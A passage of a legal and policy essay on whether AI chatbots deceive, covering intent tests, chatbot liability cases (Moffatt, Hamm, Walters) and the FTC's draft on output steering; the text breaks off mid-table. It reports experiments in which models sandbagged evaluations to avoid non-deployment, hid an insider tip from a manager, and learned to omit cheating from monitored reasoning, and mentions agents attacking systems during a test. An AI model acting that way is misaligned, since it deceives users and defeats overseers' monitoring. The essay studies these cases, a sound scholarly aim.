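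In the insurance example, the homeowner wrongly believes that she has flood cover. A tester could find out whether the model "believes" it too by asking directly whether the policy pays for damage from a river, or by giving the model a flood claim to assess. If it answers no and rejects the claim, it acts as though floods are excluded. Whether the model intended her mistake depends on what would have happened if she had been bound to think she had flood cover, whatever the chatbot wrote. If the full answer would then have served the model just as well, her mistake was part of the reason for the short answer. If the model would still have given the short answer, because its training favoured short answers, it did not intend her mistake.

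The tester can't set a customer's beliefs in advance, so they would have to vary the model's input. Suppose the insurer has told the model to increase renewals, and the tester asks it the homeowner's question 1,000 times under each of three sets of instructions. The results are invented.

| Instructions to the model | Answers that leave out floods, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Answer customers' questions | 200 |
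| Answer customers' questions and increase renewals | 700 |
| Answer customers' questions and increase renewals; this customer has already renewed | 220 |

The renewal target adds 500 omissions, and 480 of them disappear when leaving out floods can no longer win a renewal. We would expect this if the model omitted floods to keep customers. The 200 omissions that occur without the target look more like ordinary error.

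The tester would still have to rule out other explanations, such as that a sales target might make every answer shorter. If the model also began leaving out the telephone number for claims, a detail that would not discourage anyone from renewing, brevity would be the better explanation. Even a clear result would show only the model's general tendency under these instructions, not whether the homeowner's answer was one of the 500 or one of the 200.

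Jones and Bergen use the term "strategic deception" for behaviour like this, in which a system can give true answers but misleads when its instructions or rewards favour doing so. They list three reasons why a model might seem to deceive. Its initial training text may have included examples of deception, its developer may have rewarded deception in later training, or it may be following instructions in the conversation. In the first case, probably nobody wanted the result. In the second, an investigator would look to whoever chose the reward, and in the third, to the deployer or user. In the invented results, the renewal target came from the insurer, so the experiment is as much evidence about the insurer as about the model.

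Ashton and Franklin (2025) argue in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* that trained systems can intend things without planning. They discuss software that learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation, with no internal model of what will follow. They rely on the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, under which people intend a result if they want it, believe that an action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. This definition does not mention planning, and people do many things intentionally out of habit.

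The comparison is persuasive about planning but weaker about belief. A person who habitually omits bad news usually understood at some point why omitting it helped. A chatbot could acquire the same habit because answers that left out exclusions earned more reward, without representing what customers would conclude from them. Under Duff's definition, it would lack the belief that connects the action to the result. The developer might have that belief, and a court can question the developer about it.

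### Definitions that leave intent out

Some researchers define AI deception without mentioning intent. In the broadest version that Jones and Bergen describe, a system deceives whenever its output is false or leads someone to a false belief. By this definition the chatbot deceived the homeowner, whatever the tester found, and nobody would need the insurer's instructions or the developer's training records to establish it. The definition also covers harm from plain errors, which may be most of the harm people suffer.

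A definition of deception that ignores intent cannot distinguish a model that makes random mistakes from one that misleads people when doing so is advantageous. Jones and Bergen value this distinction because the second kind of model may be more dangerous, especially if someone malicious is instructing it. They still use "deception" broadly in their review because published experiments often do not show why a model misled anyone. They admit that ordinary usage would require an intent to deceive and that some of what they call deception might better be called misleading output.

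Instead of requiring intent, Evans and colleagues call a falsehood an AI lie if the system selected it for how well it served the speaker and hardly at all for its accuracy. But they recommend that the first legal or industry standard target "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. An assessor would compare the statement with the facts and with what other current systems can do, and would not have to establish what the model believed.

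They prefer this to a rule that AI systems should only say what they believe, because a developer could reward a model for a convenient falsehood and then check only that its statements match its beliefs. The model could satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. Directors who honestly believe a false prospectus are already safe from a claim in deceit, and a belief-based rule for AI would let developers create the same defence by training a model to believe what suits them.

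Their proposal requires someone to decide what is true, and they worry that governments could use that power for propaganda or censorship. It would also be difficult to apply to the insurer. "Your policy covers burst pipes and leaking appliances" is true, so an assessor who compared those words with the policy would find nothing wrong. Under a truth standard, an assessor can detect a half-truth only by also judging what the words imply, which requires something like a reasonable-listener test.

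### The evidence about models' beliefs and motives

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) reviews several experiments on whether models give answers that conflict with what they otherwise treat as true. In one, researchers told a model to answer wrongly if the correct answer might provide dangerous information. It gave wrong answers to questions it answered correctly under other instructions. In another, a model learned that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. Its score fell, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

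A third experiment looks more like fraud. The model managed an imaginary share portfolio, received an insider tip and came under pressure to improve its results. It sometimes hid the tip when reporting to its manager, after writing that it could not admit to using inside information. A court would treat the same conduct by a human trader as evidence of guilt.

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, think researchers have drawn conclusions too quickly from such results. They compare the field with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes, ran few controls and wanted the animals to succeed. The psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.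 Summerfield and colleagues ask AI researchers to use proper control conditions and to avoid mental terms that the evidence does not support, as in one paper's statement that models "understand that they are scheming".

The critics do not deny that models might scheme, and they accept that there is good evidence that models can deceive when instructed to. Their criticism is strongest where the experimenters supplied the motive. A model that gives wrong answers because its instructions require them is obeying, and the clearest intent belongs to whoever wrote the instructions. If an insurer wrote them, a court could find the insurer liable without deciding anything about the model's mind. The share-trading experiment is harder to dismiss this way, because the instructions did not tell the model to hide the tip. But the scenario was fictional, and we cannot tell from a few alarming transcripts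 how often the model would have written something similar without the tip or the pressure.

The intermediate steps that many current models write out before they answer may be unreliable evidence of intent, even though they resemble a confession. Summerfield and colleagues describe a study in which researchers gave a model hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions. The model often switched to the suggested answer, but its reliance on the hint appeared in its written reasoning in only 20 to 30 per cent of cases. Since written reasoning can omit a real influence on the answer, it could also include a motive that did not affect the answer.

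In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated a group of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that had attacked another company's systems during a test. METR inferred from records of their actions and messages that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. This is better evidence of intent than a single transcript from an invented scenario, because investigators could compare many agents' messages with their actions. Courts infer human motives in much the same way. But an inference about what a group of agents was pursuing does not prove that one model meant to mislead one customer.

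Such records may also become less useful. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its model's written reasoning had become less monitorable, meaning that people who read it were less likely to notice misconduct. Summerfield and colleagues had already described one way this can happen. When researchers monitored a model's reasoning to stop it from cheating, the model appeared to learn to leave the cheating out of what it wrote. A court should therefore give more weight to an incriminating line in a model's reasoning than to the absence of one, and should want behavioural tests in either case.

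Researchers might eventually avoid the problem by reading a model's internal workings directly. Evans and colleagues imagine a kind of lie detector that would compare a model's statements with what it internally represents as true. Even a perfect one would probably miss the insurer's answer, because a model that represents floods as excluded can mention burst pipes without contradicting that. To detect the half-truth, researchers would need to find out what the model represents about the customer's beliefs, which is harder to measure.

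### Objective standards and what they miss

The evidence could support a claim that a particular model tends to mislead under particular incentives, but it is a poor basis for a law that requires proof of a guilty mind behind each answer. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that the law should not look for a guilty mind in the software. Current AI agents do not have intentions as humans do, so companies might escape liability by using AI if liability depends on intention. They propose applying objective standards, under which courts judge conduct regardless of what the actor intended.

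Ayres and Balkin want to keep attention on the people who design, deploy, offer and use AI. In their copyright example, a court would ask whether the AI company had made sufficient efforts to reduce the risk of infringement, rather than whether each output infringed someone's rights. For the insurer, the equivalent question would be whether it had tested the chatbot on ordinary questions about cover, read the complaints and corrected the problems it found.

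English negligence law already permits much of this. The Law Commission explains that a harm can be reasonably foreseeable even if it is unlikely, and even if the exact way it comes about is not foreseeable. An insurer could hardly argue that a chatbot giving someone an incomplete answer about cover was unforeseeable. But if the insurer had taken all reasonable precautions, it would not be liable, and the homeowner would bear the loss. The Taskforce similarly expects the relevant carelessness to lie more often in how people designed, tested and deployed the system than in its output.

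The argument from immunity is persuasive, but less so for companies that leave records. An insurer can still be liable under an intent test if it wrote the incriminating instruction or ignored the complaints, even though software composed the words. The test fails where everyone was careless, or where responsibility was so divided that nobody knew enough to have the required intent. These may well be the most common cases, and objective standards are most useful for them.

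The main reason for not abandoning intent, given by Ashton and Franklin, is that some conduct is wrong only because of its purpose. A legal system that refuses to identify intent in algorithms therefore cannot enforce laws against such conduct. They consider laws against deception the largest group of these. Their argument applies most directly to fraudulent concealment, and less to consumer laws that never required intent.

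Two hypothetical insurers each have a chatbot that gives a misleading answer about floods in 2 of every 100 relevant conversations. The first has worked hard to bring the figure down from 9 in 100. The second had almost eliminated the errors, then told its model to leave out the flood exclusion for customers who live beside rivers and are about to renew. A regulator that looked only at the error rate would treat the two insurers as equally careful, and if it tolerated 3 in 100, it would approve both. The second insurer is steering, which means deliberately designing a model's answers to serve an aim that its users do not expect. The FTC also distinguishes steering from error.

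Ayres and Balkin could fairly answer that the second insurer fails their standard too, since a company that creates a risk on purpose has not tried to reduce it. But the regulator would discover this only by reading the instructions and finding out why the insurer wrote them. An objective standard therefore works well against deliberate deception only if regulators examine how a company designed its system as well as the results.

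Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose a position between these. They would let courts use a list of factors to decide whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional under a particular legal rule, without making the system a legal person. According to the law firm Jones Walker, they separate an entity's status from the attribution of intent and responsibility, and the responsibility could fall on developers, deployers, integrators or users. This would help if an AI system pursued a misleading strategy over many conversations and no individual had planned it. A court could recognise the strategy and then decide which company is responsible for it.

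Companies could use the model's apparent intent as an excuse. An insurer might say that its chatbot had developed its own plan to hide the exclusion and that the insurer's staff had not expected it. If true, that could be a good defence to fraud, but the insurer should still have to compensate the homeowner. To check the claim, a court would need the chatbot's instructions, training rewards and test results, and the dates of the complaints. The insurer and the developer hold all of these, and a customer is unlikely to obtain them unless the law requires the companies to keep them and hand them over.

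## The reasonable listener of a chatbot's answer

A reasonable-listener test does not depend on what the insurer or the model intended, so the homeowner does not need the insurer's instructions to its chatbot, which she may never obtain, to show that the answer was misleading.

Machines simpler than chatbots can also display messages that nobody intended but that people reasonably attribute to a business. Suppose a faulty parking machine outside a supermarket displays "Free after 6 p.m." when parking there is never free. The machine has no intentions, and no employee wanted it to display those words. Motorists still know what the words mean and can see that the car park belongs to the supermarket, so they would reasonably take the display as the supermarket's statement about its charges.

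A company can then either deny that the words are its own, as Air Canada and a German cosmetic clinic did, or argue that nobody would reasonably take a chatbot's output as fact, as OpenAI did successfully in Georgia.

### Two companies that disowned their chatbots

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied in time. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. A representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that the answer linked to a page with the correct policy.

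In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim in British Columbia, Civil Resolution Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the dispute as negligent misrepresentation, which requires a careless untrue or misleading statement and a person who reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He considered the chatbot part of the website and the airline responsible for everything on it.

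Air Canada did not tell Rivers how the chatbot worked, and he did not need to know. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, so the link did not help the airline. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision has limited authority because it comes from a small-claims tribunal and because Air Canada defended itself poorly, for example by relying on contract terms it did not produce.

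The managing directors of Aesthetify, a German clinic, are two doctors whom the public knows as Dr Rick and Dr Nick. When asked in April 2025 whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot on the clinic's website said yes and offered to book an appointment. Asked about their titles again, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and then in "aesthetic treatments". The last two titles do not exist in Germany, and neither doctor had completed any specialist training. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued to stop the claims.

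Aesthetify replied that the chatbot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities, so its answers did not come from any human decision. Nobody could tell whether the question, the training data or something else had caused the mistake. The company also said its contractor had given the chatbot only Aesthetify's web pages and similar texts, which contained no errors about the doctors' qualifications.

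The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify in May 2026. German law on unfair commercial practices covers what a business does through technical means, and the judges relied on a 2021 decision of the Federal Court of Justice about software that assembled contracts from users' answers. No human decided what went into each contract, but the provider had decided to offer the software. The Hamm judges acknowledged that people had written the building blocks of those contracts in advance, which may not be true of a chatbot's sentences. They did not think this difference mattered, because Aesthetify had likewise decided to put the chatbot on its website and could influence its answers to customers.

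The court cited the repair as evidence of that influence. After the association complained, Aesthetify had an instruction added to answer neutrally when a question contained the word "Facharzt", meaning specialist, and a filter that removed the word from answers. This proves less than the court thought. A filter on one word prevents a known mistake, but it is little evidence that the company can prevent mistakes nobody has found yet, and the chatbot could perhaps still call the doctors "certified surgeons". The company's decision to let software answer its customers is a better reason to hold it responsible, and that reason would apply even if the repair had been difficult.

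The court added that Aesthetify would have lost even if liability had required carelessness. Botched cosmetic procedures get a lot of publicity, so the company should have expected customers to ask about qualifications and should have tested the chatbot's answers before launch.

The judges read the chatbot's answers as an average consumer considering cosmetic treatment would. They counted themselves among the people the clinic was addressing, so they relied on their own knowledge and did not need a patient to testify to having believed the answers. They said such a consumer may not know how long specialist training takes but expects a "Facharzt" to have completed recognised training and passed an exam.

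DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts are in effect making companies strictly liable for what their website chatbots tell people. That is accurate for Hamm, where the association sought an injunction and did not have to prove fault. In *Moffatt*, carelessness was part of the claim, but Rivers inferred it from little more than the wrong answer. He had no evidence about how Air Canada had built or tested the chatbot. The practical difference may therefore be small.

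The Hamm court allowed an appeal against its judgment to the Federal Court of Justice, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the decision as not final in June 2026.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host and gun rights advocate, appears to have brought the first lawsuit over defamation by a chatbot. According to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (2025), Frederick Riehl, the editor of the website AmmoLand, used ChatGPT on 3 May 2023 to summarise a court complaint filed by the Second Amendment Foundation. ChatGPT's summary said that Walters was accused of embezzling money from the foundation, but the complaint did not mention him.

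Riehl had reason to doubt ChatGPT's answer. Goldman explains in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Riehl sat on the foundation's board, knew that chatbots make things up, and had seen several of OpenAI's warnings about it. He also knew that the foundation had filed the lawsuit after the knowledge cutoff of that version of ChatGPT. Within about an hour and a half, he had established that the accusation was false.

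Walters sued OpenAI anyway. The Georgia court refused to dismiss the case in January 2024, but on 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason gave judgment for OpenAI without a trial. She decided all the main issues in its favour.

- **The reasonable reader.** Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, LLC* (2025) explains that a statement is defamatory in Georgia only if readers could reasonably understand it as describing "actual facts" about the plaintiff. Cason asked how a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood the output, and concluded that such a reader could not have taken it as fact.
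- **The actual reader.** Walters also failed to show that Riehl had believed the accusation, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) reports.
- **The defendant's fault.** Defamation law requires at least negligence, and a public figure like Walters must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. Cason found neither. Walters's side had argued that a careful company would not release a system that invents accusations, but she thought that this would make a developer liable however careful it had been.
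- **Damages.** Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual loss.

The outcome was surely right, since the only person who read the accusation disbelieved it. Cason's reasoning about the reasonable reader is less useful for other cases, because it assumes that the reader knew much of what Riehl knew. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) called ChatGPT's information "obviously erroneous". It was obvious to Riehl, who sat on the board of the organisation that had supposedly lost the money. An employer who looked up Walters before hiring him would not have had Riehl's knowledge, and the employer's reaction would have harmed Walters.

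The three decisions fit together better than their results suggest, because each claim required different things.

| | *Moffatt* | Hamm | *Walters* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model listener | A customer using the airline's website | An average consumer considering cosmetic treatment | A reasonable reader in Riehl's position |
| Company's fault | Required; the tribunal found carelessness | Not required | Required; Walters did not prove it |
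| Actual belief | Required; Moffatt relied on the answer | Not required | Riehl did not believe the output |
| Warning or correction | A link to the right policy did not help | Supposed public awareness of AI errors did not help | Repeated warnings helped OpenAI |

### What the FTC thinks people expect of AI

These cases concerned what a chatbot's words conveyed about a fare, a doctor or a radio host. The FTC's draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) proposed looking for a different implied claim, about the AI system itself. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump had told the agency to address the subject. The commissioners approved the draft 2–0, and it was published in the Federal Register on 7 July 2026, with comments due by the end of the month.

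Mondaq's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* sets out the argument that AI companies, by marketing their systems as tools for solving problems, have represented "explicitly and implicitly" that the systems produce the best outputs reasonably achievable with current technology. On this argument, consumers come to expect a system to pursue the objective they give it and, unless the company tells them otherwise, to try to be accurate, so a company that secretly designs its system to pursue something else is likely to mislead them.

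The draft's main evidence that people trust AI is one developer's figure that consumers accept outputs without fact-checking them more than 90 per cent of the time. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) traces the figure to a Forbes column about research by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The figure is weak evidence of what consumers in general expect. People may skip checking because an answer does not matter much, or because they can see that it works. If the researchers counted only checks made within a conversation, they also missed anyone who looked the answer up elsewhere. The figure does suggest that few people would notice a distorted answer, which gives the FTC a reason to care about distortion even if it proves little about expectations.

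The FTC calls the forbidden conduct steering. Its best-known example is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort answers to factual questions in order to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices". A company might also steer in response to public pressure, to promote its own policy views, or to comply with a state law. In the draft, the FTC singles out Colorado's AI law, which it says pushes companies to avoid outputs that could disadvantage some groups more than others. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) notes that all but one of the agency's examples are hypothetical.

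Under the FTC's draft policy statement, hallucinations (false outputs that result from the limits of the technology) do not break the law by themselves. Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) adds that companies could still block child pornography and limit their systems to prevent cyberattacks.

A company could lawfully steer a chatbot's answers if it told users clearly enough. National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026) explains that neither a line in the terms of service nor a single notice that later disappears into fine print would be enough. The notice would have to correct the impression that the system is "designed to give the best answer possible", and it would have to be more prominent and persistent the further the design departs from what users expect.

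The Federal Register still listed the document as a proposal at the end of August, and the FTC does not appear to have published a final version by early October 2026. Even a final version would only be guidance on how the agency reads existing law, and would not bind anyone by itself.

The exemption for hallucinations and the Hamm judgment, in which a hallucination was enough for liability, seem to conflict but concern different claims. Aesthetify's chatbot made a claim about the company's doctors that was false whatever caused it. The FTC's draft concerns companies that market AI systems and their implied promise that a system is designed to be accurate, which an unintended error does not break. An American clinic or insurer should therefore not expect the exemption to protect it if its chatbot misdescribes its services, because the FTC could bring an ordinary deception case about that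 description. It would help if the final version made this clear.

### How intent comes back

The FTC's reasoning, like any reasonable-listener test, starts with how consumers understand a claim. But if they understand a company to be saying "we designed this system to give you accurate answers", the claim is about the company's intent, and nobody can tell whether it is true without finding out what the company designed the system to do. Similarly, when a street collector says that donations will go to flood victims, passers-by know what he means, but whether it is true depends on what he plans to do with the money.

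Suppose a general-purpose AI assistant recommends one insurer's policies more often than their quality deserves. This could be because its training text happened to contain many of that insurer's advertisements, or because the insurer owns the assistant and managers told engineers to favour its policies. Under the draft, only the second case is steering, even though users see the same recommendations and form the same beliefs in both.

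The FTC would have to prove less than a plaintiff in a fraud case. It would need to show that someone deliberately gave the system another objective, but not that anyone wanted to deceive users or knew they would be deceived. Neither a manager's sincere belief that everyone knew about the preference nor a good motive would be a defence. Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a summary credited to the FTC, confirms that steering can be deceptive even when a company does it to obey state law.

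But the evidence would come from the same internal records as under an intent test. The FTC can compel companies to produce these records, so they are easier for the agency to get than for the homeowner.

In a harder case between the two versions, the developer discovers in March that the advertisements have skewed its assistant's recommendations, sees that sales are rising, and leaves the problem alone. It did not design the fault, but by June it can hardly call the result a limit of the technology. The FTC's own account is that companies promise the best output reasonably achievable, which suggests that a developer breaks this promise when it knows about a fault and could easily correct it but does not. The final statement should treat this as steering, because otherwise companies will have a reason not to fix accidental faults that increase their profits.

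### The objections to the FTC's proposal

Many critics deny that there is a neutral system for a company to depart from. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026) argues that no "unaltered" model exists to serve as a baseline. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) similarly says that the FTC misunderstands how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means. A developer chooses which texts to train on, which answers to reward, and when the model should refuse or qualify an answer. Each choice moves the output towards some objective.

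The objection defeats any rule that requires a company to leave its model alone. The FTC could reply that it does not need an untouched model as a baseline, because the legal comparison is with what users reasonably expect. Nobody expects an insurer's chatbot to avoid mentioning floods in order to win renewals, and we can know that without imagining an untrained chatbot. This reply works well for hidden commercial aims but is much weaker for the draft's main example. People who disagree about a country's history also disagree about which account of it is accurate, so users may not share a single expectation that a company could violate.

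The National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income consumers, says in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that more than a decade of research contradicts the assumption that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. Correcting a bias could improve accuracy. For example, if a lender's records contain few successful borrowers from one neighbourhood because the lender used to reject most applicants there, a model trained on those records will underestimate how likely residents are to repay. Adjusting the model would make its predictions more accurate. Other adjustments might make predictions worse, so the FTC would have to measure the effect in each case and cannot infer deception just from a company's wish to avoid discrimination.

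The International Center for Law & Economics objects on constitutional grounds, arguing that the First Amendment protects the editorial discretion of companies that develop language models and the rights of their users. It also expects systems that are repeatedly wrong to do badly in the market. The FTC's best answer is that it would require honesty about the product and leave companies free to build a model with any outlook. American law has long allowed the government to act against false claims about products. But this defense depends on how the agency uses its power, because officials who decide which chatbot answers are distorted, and then require a persistent notice saying so, come close to judging the opinions themselves. The FTC (2026) also weakened its case by asking in its press release for experiences of "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends" and hardly mentioning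 commercial ends.

The market argument is also weaker for steering than for ordinary errors, because customers can abandon a chatbot that is often obviously wrong but will not leave over a slant they cannot detect.

In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) agrees with the FTC that people who make important decisions with AI deserve to know if a company has designed it to pursue something materially different from what they expect. But he thinks the FTC's theory of implied claims departs from its 1983 policy on deception. Free Press (2026), an advocacy group, also insists that the FTC must still prove the usual elements of deception, and points out that its earlier AI cases involved deceptive claims companies had made about their products.

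This may be the most useful objection, because the FTC can answer it. In *Kraft*, the agency could find the implied claim in particular commercials. Here it infers one promise from years of marketing by a whole industry, although one company may advertise reliable research and another may sell a chatbot for role play. If the FTC quoted the defendant's own advertisements in each case and tested how customers understood them, it would be applying its ordinary law of deception. The Cato Institute's *Public Comment re* recommends educating users instead of regulating. Education could help people allow for random errors, but it would not tell the homeowner that her insurer had instructed its chatbot to avoid mentioning floods.

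### What a warning tells the user

Most chatbots carry some notice that their answers may be wrong. Cason gave these notices weight. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) reports that she noted ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl that it sometimes provides inaccurate information. The Hamm judges refused to assume that consumers know chatbots can be wrong. They said that many people put particular trust in computer-generated answers because they think machines make fewer mistakes than humans. They added that Aesthetify would hardly have used a chatbot to talk to customers if customers distrusted chatbots.

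Neither court had much evidence about ordinary users. Cason considered one unusually well-informed man, and the Hamm judges cited no study for their view of public trust. Their last point is weak as psychology, since people can use a chatbot to book an appointment without believing everything it tells them. It is stronger as an argument about fairness, because a company that offers a chatbot to answer customers' questions should not be able to say afterwards that they were foolish to believe the answers.

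A general warning also does not change what an answer means. If the homeowner reads "AI can make mistakes" below the sentence about burst pipes, she still understands the sentence as a description of her policy, though she may be a little less sure that it is correct. How much the warning should affect her behaviour depends on how likely a mistake is, what it would cost her, and how hard the answer is to check.

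Suppose that one answer in 50 about cover is wrong, that a wrong answer would leave her without flood cover, and that she has a one in 100 chance each year of a flood costing $50,000. Her expected yearly loss from not checking is

0.02 × 0.01 × $50,000 = $10

A sensible person could decide that this is not worth an hour reading the policy document. But if 100,000 customers make the same decision, about 2,000 will get wrong answers, about 20 of those will have a flood in a given year, and together they will lose $1 million. The insurer could prevent most of this by correcting the chatbot once. So a warning can be accurate and customers can reasonably ignore it, while the company remains much better placed to prevent the harm. If the error rate falls to one in 500, the expected loss from not checking falls to $1, and each customer has even less reason to heed the same warning.

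A lawyer filing a document in court, or a journalist about to accuse someone of embezzlement, has more at stake than an ordinary customer and has a professional duty to check a chatbot's answer. This is a good reason for the court in *Walters* to give more weight to warnings than the tribunal in *Moffatt* gave to a link.

What a warning covers also matters. "AI can make mistakes" suggests accidents and does not disclose that the company has instructed the chatbot to leave out exclusions. It may even mislead, because a customer who later notices the omission will assume it was a mistake. The warning also does little about half-truths. The homeowner could check both items in the chatbot's answer against her policy, find them correct, and still not think of floods. "This answer may not list every exclusion" would be a better warning.

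### An audience of one

A court can describe an advertisement's audience, even if the judges disagree about how careful its members are. A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, and the system may have tailored the answer to what she has told it. The law has not settled who the reasonable listener is in that situation. Under Cason, the reasonable reader knows what the actual reader knew. The Hamm judges took the clinic's potential patients as the audience, and it did not matter who had typed the questions.

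The insurer's chatbot might give the same answer about burst pipes and leaking appliances to two customers, one who has mentioned that she is an insurance broker and another who has said that he just bought his first house, beside a river, and finds his policy confusing. The answer is much more likely to mislead him. A court that asked only about the average policyholder would ignore what the customers had told the chatbot. But it would go too far if it considered everything about each customer, because it would then hold the insurer responsible for confusion that the insurer had no means of noticing.

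A sensible compromise would assume a reasonable listener who fits whatever the user told the chatbot and otherwise knows what an average customer knows. Courts already treat advertisements aimed at a particular group in a similar way. Under this rule, the buyer beside the river would have a strong case, while the broker would have a weak one unless she had never mentioned her job, in which case the court would treat her as an ordinary customer. Defamation would still need its own approach, because a false accusation harms someone's reputation only if its actual readers believe it.

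The rule is harder to apply when a chatbot keeps information from earlier conversations. The insurer might hold a note from last year that a customer is 82 and has trouble with long documents. If the chatbot used the note to give her a shorter answer that left out floods, the personalisation caused the half-truth and a court should take her age into account. If the chatbot didn't use the note, the case against the insurer is weaker, though under European law it might still matter whether the insurer could have foreseen that customers like her would misunderstand. Judging companies by everything they store could encourage them to delete what customers have told them, which would be good for privacy but bad for the customers who most need a careful answer.

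Users also influence the answers they receive. The Hamm judges did not have to decide whether a company is responsible for false answers that a user provokes with a leading question, because the questions to Aesthetify's chatbot were neutral. But many real users ask leading questions. A homeowner might well type, "Floods are covered, aren't they?" An employee who knew they weren't would correct her, and she has no reason to expect less of the chatbot. She may not know that the wording of a question can affect the answer.

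Finally, when a chatbot's answers vary, it is unclear which consumers the FTC should count when it asks whether a practice misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers. Suppose 1,000 homeowners ask about water damage, 970 get an answer that mentions the flood exclusion, and 30 get one that leaves it out and are all misled. Those 30 are 3 per cent of the people who asked, but 100 per cent of those who received the incomplete answer. The phrase "significant minority" comes from a time when companies showed everybody the same advertisement, so the two percentages would have been the same. The other 970 answers should not affect a customer's claim for compensation, because she read only her own. The Hamm court took the same approach to an injunction, treating three false answers as enough without considering how many visitors had received a correct one.

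## Measuring false beliefs across millions of conversations

A homeowner who sues over the chatbot's answer needs only her own conversation with it. But a regulator deciding how urgently to act, or a court calculating a whole group of customers' losses, needs to know how many people formed the same false belief. If the insurer had printed an advertisement, an expert could show it to a sample of people and question them, but the chatbot may never have given exactly the same answer twice.

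According to Klass, regulating by measured effects works only for features that recur in much the same form, which he calls repeat elements. The 1968 Florida case *Vokes v. Arthur Murray* shows what falls outside this limit. Over sixteen months, a dancing school allegedly flattered Audrey Vokes, a widow of 51 with no family, into buying 2,302 hours of lessons for just over $31,000. Researchers could test whether the school's bronze, silver and gold medals make people buy more lessons, but they could hardly recreate her emotional state, her teachers' knowledge of how well she danced and sixteen months of compliments in one experiment.

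Klass gives three reasons for the limit. Experimenters must be able to reproduce what they test. Good studies are expensive, so they make sense only if the results apply to many transactions. And companies need to know in advance what the law expects of them, but a one-off deal is studied only after it has gone wrong.

### What repeats when the wording changes

Chatbots repeat themselves more than the variety of their sentences suggests. When thousands of customers ask some version of "Am I covered for water damage?", the answers may variously mention burst pipes, leaking appliances or overflowing baths, yet usually leave out floods. The insurer's written instructions to the chatbot are also the same in every conversation until someone edits them, and so is the display. If the chat window shows three lines and puts the rest behind a "read more" button, customers who don't click it won't see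 an exclusion in the fourth line.

An expert can vary any of these and measure the result. She can also ask the chatbot the same question a thousand times, which nobody could do with a dancing teacher. The study costs little per person who asks the question, and the company can learn the results while the chatbot is still in use. A regulator could then write the kind of specific rule Klass thinks this method requires, such as "An answer to a general question about water damage must state whether the policy covers floods."

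The effect of long, personal conversations is harder to measure. Suppose a chatbot has talked to a widowed customer every evening for a year, remembered her worries and praised her judgement before recommending a policy. An expert could test the effect of one habit, such as the praise, but not how all the habits together affected this customer. Her claim would have to rest on what the chatbot's words meant or what someone at the company intended.

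### From a sample of answers to a number of people

Suppose the insurer's chatbot has 2,000,000 conversations in a year, and a court wants to know how many customers it misled about floods.

The expert first defines the type of question precisely enough that two people would sort the conversations the same way. "What happens if water gets into my house?" would count as a general question about water damage, but "Is my dishwasher covered?" would not. She finds that 3 per cent of conversations qualify.

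She then draws 500 of these at random and gives them to raters who do not know which side is paying. They mark an answer as incomplete if the chatbot never says that the policy excludes floods. They need to read the whole conversation, because the chatbot may leave the exclusion out of its first answer but mention it in its third. They mark 200 of the 500 (40 per cent) as incomplete.

Next she surveys two groups of 300 people, as she did for the advertisement. She shows one group the incomplete answers and the other the same answers with the exclusion added. Suppose the net deception rate is again 21 points. Finally, she multiplies this rate by exposure, the number of people who received such answers.

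| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about water damage | 3% of 2,000,000 | 60,000 |
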